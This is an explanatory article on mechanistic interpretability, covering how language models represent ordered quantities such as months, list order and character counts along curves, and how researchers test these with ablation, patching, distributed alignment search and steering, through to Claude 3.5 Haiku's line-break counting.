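# Causal interventions on curved representations of position and number in language models

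## Curved representations and how to change them

Large language models, the neural networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, handle many ordered quantities, including the month a question mentions, the size of a number, and the count of characters on the current line. In several cases that researchers have examined closely, the model represents such a quantity as a position along a curve in its internal activity. A plot can reveal the curve, but to learn whether the model's answers depend on it, researchers have to move the position while the model is running and record what happens to the output. This kind of experiment is called a causal intervention and is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks compute their outputs.

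### Inside a transformer

Almost all of these models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It first replaces each token with a vector, which is a list of numbers, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. It computes the probabilities from the vector that the final layer produces for the last token. The smallest version of GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) has 768 numbers in each vector and 12 layers, while Llama 3.1 8B (Meta, 2024) has 4,096 numbers in each vector and 32 layers.

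Layers change these vectors by adding to them. Researchers call the running total for a token the residual stream, and the list of numbers that it holds at one layer an activation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, write a layer as two additions, leaving out a rescaling step:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention part consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. For each token, a head computes a set of weights over that token and the ones before it, forms a weighted sum of what it extracts from their vectors, and adds the result to the token's stream. Heads are the only parts that carry information from one token to another. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each token separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to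 each number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original length. The entries of the longer list are the MLP's neurons.

A token's activation at any layer equals its starting vector plus everything that attention heads and MLPs have added so far, so overwriting it changes the input to every later step at that token. But heads may already have copied the old information to other tokens, so the right change can have no effect if it is made at the wrong layer or token.

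### From a direction to a curve

The simplest guess about how an activation, a list of 4,096 numbers, stores a concept is the linear representation hypothesis, which says that each concept has its own direction. On this view, a dot product with that direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding more of the direction pushes the model's behaviour towards the concept. The strong form of the hypothesis says that an activation is a weighted sum of such directions and nothing else. A related idea, superposition, holds that models represent far more concepts than they have dimensions by giving them directions that are only nearly perpendicular. Barez and colleagues find enough support for the linear hypothesis to call it a useful approximation, but too many counterexamples to call it a law.

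The hours on a clock show where the guess runs into trouble. Along a single direction, 12 and 1 sit at opposite ends, although they are one hour apart. A circle does better:

hour t → (cos(2πt/12), sin(2πt/12))

This puts 12 o'clock at (1, 0), 3 o'clock at (0, 1), 6 o'clock at (−1, 0) and 9 o'clock at (0, −1). Neighbouring hours, including 12 and 1, are now about 0.52 apart, and opposite hours are 2 apart. The angle alone fixes a point on the circle, so the circle has one intrinsic dimension, but the smallest flat space that contains it is a plane, which has two. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found months and weekdays in circular order inside GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, then used the same formula for months and a seven-day version for weekdays. A Fourier feature is a pair of directions that holds the cosine and sine of a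 number for one period, so the clock is a Fourier feature of period 12.

*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) gives a general definition of a representation manifold. Each value that a concept can have maps to its own point in activation space, with no jumps, and these points form the manifold. An interval of values gives a curve, a circle of values gives a loop, and a rectangle of values, such as latitude by longitude, gives a sheet. Any of these can bend through more dimensions than the concept itself has. The manifold's subspace is the smallest flat space that contains it. In the experiments on position and number, the manifold is nearly always a curve or a loop, and its subspace has between two and a few dozen dimensions.

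Measured curves are rarely as regular as the clock. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) found that GPT-2 represents the years 1900 to 1999 along a curve that bends through three dimensions even in a simplified plot. The years are still in nearly perfect order along it. When they ranked the points by distance along the curve from 1900, the rank correlation with the true years was above 0.99 on one standard measure and 0.97 on another. The bending keeps neighbouring values distinguishable without a separate dimension for each, which seems to benefit models.

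The word "linear" causes confusion here. Engels and colleagues split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims, that every feature lies along a single line and that an activation is a sum of features. Curves contradict only the claim about lines. Modell keeps the sum and writes it as

x = φ(z) + η

where z is the value of the quantity, φ(z) is its point on the curve, and η is everything else that the activation holds. Most of the interventions below amount to changing φ(z) and leaving η alone.

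### How researchers find the curve

The search for a curved representation starts by discarding most of the 4,096 dimensions, because nobody can picture that many. Researchers usually run the model on many prompts, group the activations by the true value of the quantity, and average each group. Averaging removes much of η. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the perpendicular directions along which the averages vary most, ranked by variance. The clock would give twelve averages of 4,096 numbers each. If two components account for nearly all the variance and the twelve points form a ring in the right order, the activations contain the circle.

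Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, did this for the number of characters since the last line break in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They computed an average for each count from 1 to 150, and six components held 95% of the variance. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, also fit a spline, a smooth curve, through their averages, which gives points between the values they measured.

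Sparse dictionary methods, unlike PCA on averages, don't require the researcher to know in advance which quantity to sort by. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary, and a crosscoder does the same for several layers together. Each direction is called a feature, and ideally is active on one recognisable kind of input. A curve appears in the dictionary as a family of features that are active over overlapping ranges of the quantity. Gurnee and colleagues found ten such features for the character count, including one active at roughly 35 to 55 characters and another at roughly 45 to 65.

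Engels and colleagues turned this into an automatic search. They grouped dictionary directions that point nearly the same way, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and scored each group by how hard it was to split into simpler features. Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the weekdays ranked 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. That is a decent result for a method given no information about calendars, but many other high-scoring groups remain uninterpreted.

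Researchers can also train a probe, a simple classifier or regression that predicts the quantity from the activation h. A linear probe computes w·h + b, with w and b fitted to labelled examples. On the residual stream after layer 1 of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a linear probe predicts the character count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. Gurnee and colleagues warn against concluding from this that the model keeps the count along a straight line. For example, if a helix represents each value t by the point (cos t, sin t, t), a probe that reads the third coordinate recovers t without error, even though the points do not lie on a line. Moving an activation along the third axis alone would give it the height of one value and the angle of another.

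### Why a good probe is not enough

A more basic problem is that finding a quantity in an activation doesn't show that the model uses it. Researchers train the probe themselves, and the model's later layers may compute nothing from the direction it finds. The information could be left over from an earlier step, or the probe may have picked up something that is only correlated with the quantity. A flexible enough probe can even compute the quantity itself from other information in the activation. Barez and colleagues describe one safeguard, a control task in which researchers train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract that accuracy from its accuracy on the real labels. This catches probes that succeed by memorising, but it doesn't test whether the model uses the information.

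*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared language-understanding models trained on ordinary data with models trained on control data, for which a chosen grammatical property, such as the tense of the main verb, could not help with the task. Probes recovered the property about equally well from both, so a probe's success does not show that the model uses the property. A curve can mislead in the same way. Engels and colleagues mention earlier work in which Hanna and colleagues described a U-shaped arrangement of the numbers from 0 to 100 in GPT-2 and found that it played no causal part in the model's answers.

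An intervention tests whether the model uses the part of the activation that supposedly holds the quantity. If researchers change only that part, and the output changes to match the new value, then later computation in the model uses it. Barez and colleagues therefore treat probing as a way to generate hypotheses, which interventions then have to test.

### Removing a subspace

The interventions on curves all split an activation into a part inside a chosen subspace and a remainder, then change the part inside. The split uses a matrix R whose columns are a few perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. For an activation h, Rᵀh gives its coordinates in the subspace, and R Rᵀh is the part of h that lies there.

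The bluntest option is ablation, which deletes that part:

h_new = h − R Rᵀh

Some researchers remove the activation's component in the subspace, and others replace it with its average over many prompts, which keeps the activation closer to what the later layers normally receive. Both then measure which predictions get worse. If only the predictions that need the quantity, such as position or number, get worse, the model evidently depends on something in that subspace.

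If performance doesn't change after an ablation, the model may still have been using the deleted information, because it may hold a second copy elsewhere. A drop in performance is also weak evidence by itself, since deleting almost any part of an activation can do some harm. Experimenters therefore repeat the ablation with a random subspace of the same number of dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues ran this comparison when they deleted the character-count subspace, and they also measured the effect separately for places where the next token was a line break and places where it was not. The effect was large only at line breaks, which is the only place counting characters should matter.

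A random subspace is a fair control for the number of dimensions but a weak one for the size of the change. Six random directions out of 4,096 contain on average 6/4,096 of a vector's squared length, or about 0.15%. Six directions that PCA picked for their high variance can contain far more, so the random ablation may have no effect simply because it removes so little. A stricter control would remove the same amount of activity from other directions. The separate check on unrelated predictions also helps address this problem. Gurnee and colleagues caution that many features may share the directions found by PCA. They think this is less likely for the character count, which is active at nearly every token and so leaves little room for other features.

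### Swapping one value for another

Ablation can show that a subspace matters without showing that it holds an hour, a count or a sum. For that, researchers have to write in a different value and check whether the output follows. The cheapest way is mean substitution. With μ_v as the average activation over all examples where the quantity has the value v,

h_new = h − μ_v + μ_w

turns an activation for v into one for w. Modell's equation shows why this ought to work. If the other content η is unrelated to the value, it has the same average for every value and cancels out of the difference, leaving μ_w − μ_v = φ(w) − φ(v), which is exactly the step from one point on the curve to the other. If η is related to the value, the swap brings along some of that other content too. Long lines, for instance, might come mostly from one kind of document. Restricting the swap to the subspace limits the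 contamination, and Gurnee and colleagues ran their experiment both with the whole average and with only its six-dimensional part.

Patching takes the new value from a second prompt. Researchers run the model on an original prompt and on a counterfactual one, and carry over the part of the activation inside the subspace. In Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), *Arithmetic in the Wild*, a study of calendar questions in Llama 3.1 8B, the formula is equivalent to

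h = h_o + R Rᵀ(h_c − h_o)

where h_o is the activation from the original prompt and h_c the one from the counterfactual prompt. If the subspace is the whole space, this simply replaces h_o with h_c.

As a small example with invented numbers, suppose activations have three dimensions and the clock circle lies in the plane spanned by the columns of R, r₁ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and r₂ = (0, 0, 1). The third perpendicular direction, (−0.8, 0.6, 0), encodes something unrelated, such as the text's formality. The original prompt mentions 12 o'clock and has formality 5, while the counterfactual mentions 3 o'clock and has formality 10.

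- The original activation is 1·r₁ + 0·r₂ + 5·(−0.8, 0.6, 0), so h_o = (−3.4, 3.8, 0).
- The counterfactual activation is 0·r₁ + 1·r₂ + 10·(−0.8, 0.6, 0), so h_c = (−8, 6, 1).
- The difference h_c − h_o is (−4.6, 2.2, 1).
- Its coordinates in the plane are 0.6·(−4.6) + 0.8·2.2 = −1 and 1.
- Mapped back into three dimensions, that is −r₁ + r₂ = (−0.6, −0.8, 1).
- The patched activation is (−3.4, 3.8, 0) + (−0.6, −0.8, 1) = (−4, 3, 1).

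The coordinates of (−4, 3, 1) in the plane are (0, 1), which correspond to 3 o'clock, and its formality is still 5. Changing only the hour changed all three entries of the vector. No single entry encodes the hour, so swapping entries one at a time would have changed formality too.

### Letting an algorithm find the subspace

PCA or a probe can supply R. PCA picks directions by how much the activations vary along them, and a probe picks them by how well they predict the target variable, but neither criterion depends on what the model does next. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, chooses R by the effect of the patch itself.

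DAS needs a hypothesis in the form of a small algorithm. For clock questions, it might be "take the starting hour, add the interval, wrap around at 12". Suppose the original prompt asks for the time two hours after 12 o'clock, and the counterfactual prompt asks for the time five hours after 3 o'clock. Without patching, the model should answer 2 and 8. If only the starting hour is patched from the counterfactual into the original, the algorithm predicts 3 + 2 = 5, which is not the answer to either prompt. DAS starts with an initial R, uses it to patch, compares the model's output with the predicted 5, and adjusts R by gradient descent to bring the two closer. It repeats this over many pairs of prompts while the model's parameters stay frozen. The researcher sets the number of dimensions beforehand and often tries several.

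A toy network from Geiger and colleagues shows why the search is useful. The network computes "p and q" for two inputs that are each 0 or 1. It rotates the pair by 20 degrees, adds the two resulting numbers, subtracts 1.8, and outputs "true" if the result is positive. Its output is always correct. On the input (0, 1), the hidden numbers are about −0.34 and 0.94. If we try to change p to 1 by copying the first hidden number, 0.60, from a run on (1, 1), the result is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which is still "false", though p and q should now both be true. The swap fails because the network does represent p and q, but spreads each of them over both hidden numbers. If we instead undo the rotation before the swap and redo it afterwards, the result is 0.08, which is "true".

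The score for such tests is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of patches after which the model gives the answer the hypothesis predicts. If 950 of 1,000 patched clock questions produce the predicted answer, IIA is 0.95. A perfect score for every variable means that the network and the algorithm respond alike on the tested interventions. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes this as perfect causal alignment.

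Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) should be compared with a baseline. Random guessing among twelve hours would score about 0.08. Pairs of prompts with the same starting hour also count as successes even if the intervention does nothing, because the answer should not change. Scoring rival hypotheses on the same network also helps. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, with the objects either equal in both pairs or unequal in both. In one configuration, the hypothesis that the network first computes the two equality judgments reached an IIA of 1.00, while the hypothesis that it only stores the identity of the first object reached 0.52, about the same as random guessing.

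Because DAS searches for a subspace, it can find one that produces the right answers by accident if the search has enough freedom. Geiger and colleagues checked this by running DAS on untrained networks with random parameters. IIA was no better than chance in small networks, but it rose above chance as they made the hidden layer orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. The risk is greater if the search can bend the space as well as rotate it. Barez and colleagues cite work by Sutter and colleagues showing that a complex enough mapping can match even a random network to an algorithm of the researcher's choice. The usual defences are to keep R a plain rotation into few dimensions and to measure IIA on prompts that weren't used in the search.

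Even a legitimate perfect score can fail to show what a subspace represents. In BERT, an older language model, Geiger and colleagues found a 256-dimensional subspace that behaved in every test like a record of whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". A second search then split it almost completely into two separate records of which words were present (IIA 0.98). The subspace held the inputs to the judgment, and patching them together had the same effect as patching the judgment itself. Similarly, a high IIA for "the sum" in an arithmetic task could mean that the subspace holds the two numbers being added rather than their sum.

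### Steering to a chosen point

Patching can only deliver values that some prompt produces. Steering moves an activation to a target that the researcher picks, by any amount. The standard form adds a multiple of a fixed vector,

h_new = h + αv

where v is often the difference between two averages, and α sets the strength. With v = μ_w − μ_v and α = 1, this is mean substitution under another name. Intermediate values of α trace a straight line from one value to the other, and this is linear steering.

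On the clock, steering along the straight line from 12 to 6 moves the activation from (1, 0) to (−1, 0) through (0, 0), the centre of the circle, which doesn't correspond to any hour. Manifold steering instead moves the value in small steps and looks up the point on the fitted curve for each step, so the activation passes through 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 o'clock. Wurgaft and colleagues compared the two methods, arguing that the activations along the way should resemble ones that the model produces naturally. Modell steered along a fitted curve of years in Llama 2 7B and was able to influence which release date the model gave for a song, film or book.

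All of these methods require the ability to change a model's activations while it runs. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model such as Llama, but only Anthropic can do it with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Even then, editing activations during a laboratory run does not change the product that Anthropic's customers use.

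## Token order in GPT-2 and Llama 2

Researchers looked for representations of position in open-weight models before anyone examined how Claude counts characters. In GPT-2 they studied a token's place in the input, counted in tokens, and in Llama 2 they studied order of mention. For example, if a passage lists the contents of seven boxes, the box in the third clause is number three, however long the clauses are. The curve in GPT-2 is more striking, but the experiments on Llama 2 reveal more about what a model uses to produce an answer.

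### The helix in GPT-2

GPT-2 stores a table of 1,024 vectors, one for each position in its longest possible input, and adds the matching vector to each token's own vector before the first layer. These position vectors are learned during training, as the 2024 research note *Understanding Positional Features in Layer 0 SAEs* points out. In the smallest GPT-2, three principal components hold about 90% of the variance among the vectors, and in those three dimensions the points trace a helix from the start of the input to the end.

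The first and last vectors are outliers, and the first hundred or so deviate from the helix, which looks much cleaner without them. The helix is clear in eight of nine GPT-2 models, including five that Stanford trained separately, but faint in the largest, GPT-2 XL.

The explanations for the helix are informal. An idealised version puts token t at

p(t) = (cos ωt, sin ωt, ct)

Moving from p(t) to p(t − n) takes a rotation by −ωn in the first two coordinates and a subtraction of cn in the third, whatever t is. A head that attends n tokens back could therefore apply the same operation everywhere in the text. A straight line also has this property, so the property alone doesn't explain the helix. The usual argument against a line is that it must be long to keep 1,024 points distinguishable, and GPT-2 rescales its vectors before each attention part and MLP, which would erase much of the difference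 between long vectors of different lengths. Coiling the line keeps neighbours apart within a smaller region. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't predict the number of turns in the helix, which is higher in the Stanford models than in OpenAI's.

### Blurring the positions

To test whether GPT-2 needs the exact position vectors, researchers split the table of vectors into groups of neighbouring rows and replaced each row with its group's average. With groups of ten, for example, ten tokens in a row receive the same position vector. GPT-2's output barely changed with groups of five, ten or twenty, and began to break down only at around 50 or 100. On one prompt, where the right continuation depended on the order of the words "apple" and "orange", the model still gave the correct word a probability above 99%.

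So GPT-2 has another source of information about exact order, probably the rule that a head can only draw on the current token and earlier ones. Some heads in the first layers spread their attention roughly evenly over all the tokens they can see, and what they add to the residual stream depends on how much text came before. A second intervention supports this account. It left the position embedding table intact but stopped every fifth token from attending to its predecessor in the first four layers. This disrupted the pattern of a head in the fifth layer that normally attends almost entirely to the previous token.

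GPT-2 does still use the helix, however. Feeding the model a single word repeated 1,024 times and subtracting the average activation leaves mostly positional information, which also forms a helix at the third layer. This helix lies in nearly the same three-dimensional subspace as the original (the angles between the two are 8 to 10 degrees) but follows a different path through it, so using the original helix to read positions at the third layer gives wrong results. Averaging points on this later helix in groups of ten badly damaged the third-layer heads that attend to the previous token.

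The way those heads use the helix explains why they need precision. In the circular part of the helix, the head at token t scores tokens along the tangent to the curve at p(t), which gives token s a score of sin(ω(s − t)). This score rises steadily through s = t, so later tokens score higher. Scoring in the direction of p(t) would instead give cos(ω(s − t)), which is almost flat around s = t and hardly separates neighbours. The head cannot attend to tokens after t, and it also lowers the current token's score, so the previous token scores highest.

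These edits were all ablations that either made the positions less precise or blocked a source of information. None moved a token to a different point on the helix to test whether GPT-2 would process it as if it were elsewhere in the text.

### Rings and spirals in a multilingual model

Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022), in *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, found similar shapes in XLM-R, a model that fills in missing words in 100 languages. They used linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate labelled groups. Each group held 8,000 activations from one input position, drawn from 88 languages, and the positions were sixteen tokens apart. Along these directions, the activations formed curves, spirals and rings (which the paper calls toruses), and the shapes were the same across languages.

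Chang and colleagues suggest that a ring encodes position modulo some window, which is useful for judging distance between nearby tokens, while an open curve encodes absolute position. A spiral does both, depending on the viewing angle. The shapes stayed almost unchanged from the second layer to near the end of the model.

This part of the study is purely observational. Discriminant analysis is trained on position labels, so it has the same weakness as a probe. The agreement between languages is unsurprising, because XLM-R, like GPT-2, adds the same position vectors to every text. The team intervened on language but not on position. They shifted activations from one language's average to a target language's average and projected them onto the target language's subspace, which raised the share of predicted tokens in that language from 10% to 47%.

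### Stepping through a list in Llama 2

Llama 2 builds the distance between tokens into the calculation inside each attention head instead of using a table of position vectors. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) asked how the model keeps track of which item belongs to which owner. Their prompts listed seven objects and the lettered box that held each one, with statements such as "The coffee is in Box Z", and ended with "Box Z contains the". Feng and Steinhardt had proposed that models mark the members of each pair with a shared internal tag. Dai's team suspected that this tag was the pair's place in the list.

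PCA was run on the activations of the box's letter in the final question, the "Z" in "Box Z contains the", across 1,000 prompts. In the middle layers, most clearly layer 8 of Llama 2 7B, the activations lined up along the first component in the order the prompts had introduced the boxes. This analysis observed the activations without intervening on them.

For the intervention, they pushed the activation for the first box along that direction and let the model finish the sentence. With h for the activation and R for the directions that PCA had found, the edit is

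h_new = h + αR(Rᵀh + βv)

where v is the size of a step, β the number of steps and α a strength setting. They used v = 2.5 and α = 3, so each further step moved the activation another 7.5 units. One step should make the model name the second item, two steps the third, and so on.

In the example above, the full list was coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch, meat. Steps one to six produced stone, map, map, string, watch and meat, so the model skipped the coat and named the map twice. The paper prints two more examples from the same dataset, each also with one miss in six. Dai and colleagues explain that each place in the list covers a range of values along the direction, so a step of fixed size can fall short of the next range or jump over it. Across six datasets with different verbs, each item's score rose and then fell as the number of steps increased, peaking at roughly the matching number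 of steps.

As printed, the formula also adds three times the activation's existing component in the subspace, so an edit with zero steps still changes the activation. A second version avoids this by adding the average difference, within the subspace, between activations for the first box and activations for the target box. This is close to mean substitution, and it gave the same pattern. Stepping along the direction also worked in Llama 3 8B, Qwen1.5 7B, Pythia 6.9B and a version of Llama fine-tuned by other researchers.

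### Order or token position?

In a regular list, the third box is always the same number of tokens from the start, so the direction might encode token position and track order only as a by-product. Dai and colleagues checked this in three ways.

- They padded lists with repeated copies of an opening clause until the second box in one prompt stood at the same token position as the third box in another. PCA still found a direction along which order increased.
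- They put filler of varying length, such as "I will find out that", in front of the list. The value along the direction correlated strongly with order and almost not at all with the length of the filler.
- They inserted a long run of "ah, ah, ah" after the first pair and repeated the intervention. If a step meant "a few tokens further on", it should now have pointed at an interjection. The model named the second item, as before.

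The interjection test is the most convincing because it is an intervention, while the other two only describe where activations lie. Another comparison used sentences that mentioned a box and an object without saying that one was inside the other. Order remained almost as visible, which suggests that the subspace encodes the order in which things are mentioned and little about how they are related.

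The study's edits were limited to the box's name in the question, so they can't show how the model records order while reading the list, or which attention heads use the result. The prompts also all came from templates.

### Where order stops being enough

In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) used twenty pairs instead of seven and found that order is only one of three ways models find the right item. They tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and patched the whole activation of the last token.

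They chose their prompts so that each way of finding the item would produce a different word. In a short example, the original prompt says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. The counterfactual says that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks what Ann loves. The patched model could then answer in four ways:

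- "jam", if the patch carries the instruction to read the second item;
- "ale", if it carries the name Ann;
- "pie", if it carries a pointer to the answer itself;
- "tea", if it has no effect.

In Gemma 2 2B, order almost fully determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the other answers there were close neighbours of the item that order predicted, so the order signal is imprecise in the middle, and the name or the pointer often determines the answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also checked that the pointer was distinct from the answer. When the counterfactual answer was a word missing from the original list, such as "cod", the patched model did not produce it, but it did when the same patch was applied one layer later, after the model had looked up the answer.

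They then fitted a formula that combines the three signals and compared its predictions with the model's probabilities. It scored about 0.95 on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1. Order alone, treated as one exact place in the list, averaged 0.44, below the 0.50 of a uniform guess over all twenty items. This version scores poorly because it puts all the probability on a single item. When the formula used order alone but spread the probability over nearby items, it scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on which part of the clause the question asked for. Order therefore still explains much of the model's behavior, but Dai's description of a dial that selects the nth item is too simple for long lists. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) locates separate subspaces for order and for the entity's identity in the vectors that attention heads compare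 to determine which tokens to read.

### From a line to a grid and a chain

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) returned to the subject in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, using passages that give several facts about each person, such as where Sean was born and where he lives now. In Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B, the activations of the answer words formed a grid, with the order of the people along one axis and the order of the relations along the other. The researchers moved each answer word's activation to points across the grid's plane, and the model's score for the word was highest when the activation was in the word's own cell.

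They also ran a better control than a plain random ablation, in which they took the activation's coordinates in the grid and added them back along random directions. This should make the control edit similar in size to the real one. The control hardly changed accuracy, while the same edit along the grid's own directions lowered it sharply. The grid also reflects meaning as well as order, since relations with similar meanings ended up closer together in it.

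Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, tested whether a step in order is represented the same way in every text. Zhou gave the model a list of four facts and recorded how the last token's activation changed when the question switched from one fact to another, such as from the first to the second. Zhou averaged this change over many lists and added the resulting vector once to the model's activations on a question about a new list. If the new list begins "Petra eats the buckwheat. Freya eats the amaranth", the edited model should answer a question about Petra with "amaranth".

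| Answers that named the target fact | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector from other lists, four facts | 84.1% | 53.9% | 36.2% |
| The list's own activation for the target question | 96.9% | 96.4% | 91.9% |
| Second set of names, four facts | 75.6% | 48.4% | 20.1% |
| Second set of names, eight facts | 33.7% | 21.1% | 7.2% |

Random vectors of the same length succeeded in at most 0.01% of cases in the first test. In Llama 3.1, swapping in the list's own activation worked over 90% of the time, so the low figures for the shared vector mean it captures only part of what that model uses.

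Zhou also separated the order of facts from the order of names and from token distance. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. Vectors chosen by the order of facts worked in 65% of such cases in Qwen, and vectors chosen by the order of names never did. When filler made order and token distance point to different facts, the vector selected the fact that matched in order more often than the one that matched in distance, by 72 percentage points in Qwen, 59 in Gemma and 28 in Llama. This agrees with the interjection test on Llama 2.

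The spacing of the average activations helps to explain the trouble with long lists. In lists of eight, the averages for successive facts get closer together. In Gemma, the distance between the seventh and eighth is only 13% of the distance between the first and second. The further an average lies from its nearest neighbour, the more reliably the vector reaches it, and this spacing accounts for 82% of the variation in success within each model. Averages that lie close together are easy to confuse, which would produce the blurring that Gur-Arieh and colleagues saw in the middle of their lists.

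The chain is not straight either. Its two main directions account for between 58% and 84% of the variance, depending on the model, so the points also spread into other dimensions. But Zhou always moved activations directly from one point to another, and never tested how the model responds to an activation partway between two facts.

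## How Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks its place in a line

Much of the text that language models learn from has lines of a fixed width, including source code, old emails, court rulings and scanned articles. To continue such text correctly, a model has to produce a line break whenever the next word would run past the margin. The model receives tokens without their lengths, so it has to work out how many characters the line already holds, how many it can hold, and how many the next word needs. In October 2025, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

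### The aluminum prompt

The team's main example is a short passage about engineers choosing a metal, wrapped at 50 characters. It stops after "element with atomic number 13, also called", which takes up 42 characters of the line. The obvious next word is "aluminum", which needs ten characters, including the space before it and the full stop after it. Only eight are left, so the model should break the line, and Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the line break a probability of 0.79. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits, and the model writes it.

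The prompt doesn't state the limit of 50, so the model has to infer it from the earlier lines, each of which gives a lower and an upper bound. The first line has 49 characters, so the limit is at least 49. Adding the next word, "the", would have made that line 53 characters long, so the limit is at most 52. A limit of 52 would leave just enough room for "aluminum" and its full stop, so a line break is the most likely continuation but not the only possible one.

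Claude 3.5 Haiku can predict line breaks across a wide range of line widths. Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and put them back at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks with high probability. To find out how, they first drew an attribution graph, which shows which features strengthen or weaken which others as the model processes one prompt. In the graph for the aluminum prompt, features for the previous line's width and for the position in the current line activate features for the distance to the margin. The distance features combine with features for the word "aluminum" to activate features that predict a line break.

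### A count of 42 as a point on a curve

Two of the ten character-count features, those for roughly 35 to 55 and 45 to 65 characters, are active at "called". The ranges are approximate, so a count of 42 can activate the second. The ranges get wider further along the line, so the count becomes less precise. Gurnee and colleagues compare the features to place cells, neurons in animal brains that fire when the animal is in a particular spot.

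After layer 1, a probe trained to pick the count out of 150 options has a typical error of 5 characters. That would be too coarse for the aluminum prompt, where the word overshoots the margin by only two characters, but the representation becomes more precise over the next few layers.

The features overlap because they approximate a continuous curve through the average activations for each count. This curve resembles a helix in the first three of its six main dimensions. Rebuilding the activations from the ten features alone gives nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near each feature's direction.

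The linear probe on the count scored an R² of 0.985, but a curve can produce a score that high. Suppose points are spread evenly along a half circle from −90° to 90°, so that a point at angle θ has coordinates (cos θ, sin θ). The best linear probe for θ uses only the second coordinate and has an R² of 0.986, almost the same as the score on Claude 3.5 Haiku, even though no part of a half circle is straight. The probe captures the overall trend but misses the bend, which the model's next steps rely on.

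### Building the count from token lengths

The count starts with the lengths of individual tokens. Each token's vector already reflects its length before layer 0, and the average vectors for each token length from 1 to 14 characters lie roughly on a circle that also oscillates in a third dimension. Attention heads in layers 0 and 1 then combine the lengths. The heads' outputs affect the count about four times as much as the MLPs' outputs do.

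An attention head's weights always sum to 1, so its output is an average and it can't add up token lengths directly. Gurnee and colleagues describe an idealised head that gets round this by giving each token since the last line break a fixed weight of, say, 0.1 and putting the rest of its attention on the break, which contributes nothing to the output. If eight tokens with 42 characters in total follow the break, the output is 0.1 × 42 = 4.2, which is proportional to the character count. Ten tokens use up all the attention, so the head can't measure lines of more than ten tokens.

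The attention heads that estimate position in the line each cover a different part of it. For the first few tokens of a line, each head attends only to the line break. It then switches to spreading its attention over the recent tokens, at a different point for each head. While a head still attends to the break, the current token must be near the start of the line, so the head writes a low estimate. After the switch, it writes a higher estimate based on an average of four or five characters per token, then corrects it if the tokens it attends to are unusually short or long.

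One head in layer 0, L0H1, attends to the line break for about the first four tokens and writes an estimate of 5 to 20 characters. By about the eighth token it has stopped attending to the break, and it writes an estimate of about 40. Short tokens lower this estimate towards the 10 to 35 range, and long ones raise it. If each word, the number and the comma in "element with atomic number 13, also called" are one token each, then "called" is the eighth token, and L0H1's default of 40 is close to the true character count of 42.

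In the main three dimensions, each layer 0 head writes along what looks like a straight ray, but the sum of several heads' outputs can follow a bent path. For example, one head's output might grow from 0 to 1 over the first 20 characters and then stay there, while a second head's output, in a perpendicular direction, grows from 0 to 1 between 20 and 40 characters. Their sum moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (1, 1), a path with a corner. More heads with overlapping ranges would round off the corner. The five most important heads in layer 0 predict the count with an R² of 0.93. Heads in layer 1 work similarly but can also use layer 0's estimate, and eleven heads across the two layers reach 0.97.

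The model measures the width of earlier lines in much the same way, using partly different heads, and stores the result at the line break. Gurnee and colleagues did not work out how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines into one limit. It could use the longest line or give more weight to recent ones.

### Comparing 42 with 50

The model now has a count of 42 at "called" and a width of about 50 at the previous line break. Attention heads compare the two. A head multiplies the current token's vector by one matrix to get a query, and each earlier token's vector by another to get a key. The larger the dot product of the query and a key, the more the head attends to that earlier token.

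In the residual stream, the direction for a count is most similar to the direction for the same width, but their cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones) reaches only about 0.25. Some heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, apply two matrices that raise the similarity to nearly 1 and make a slightly larger width the best match for a count. In effect, such a head rotates the count curve onto the width curve with a small offset. A randomly chosen head in the same layer produces almost no such pattern.

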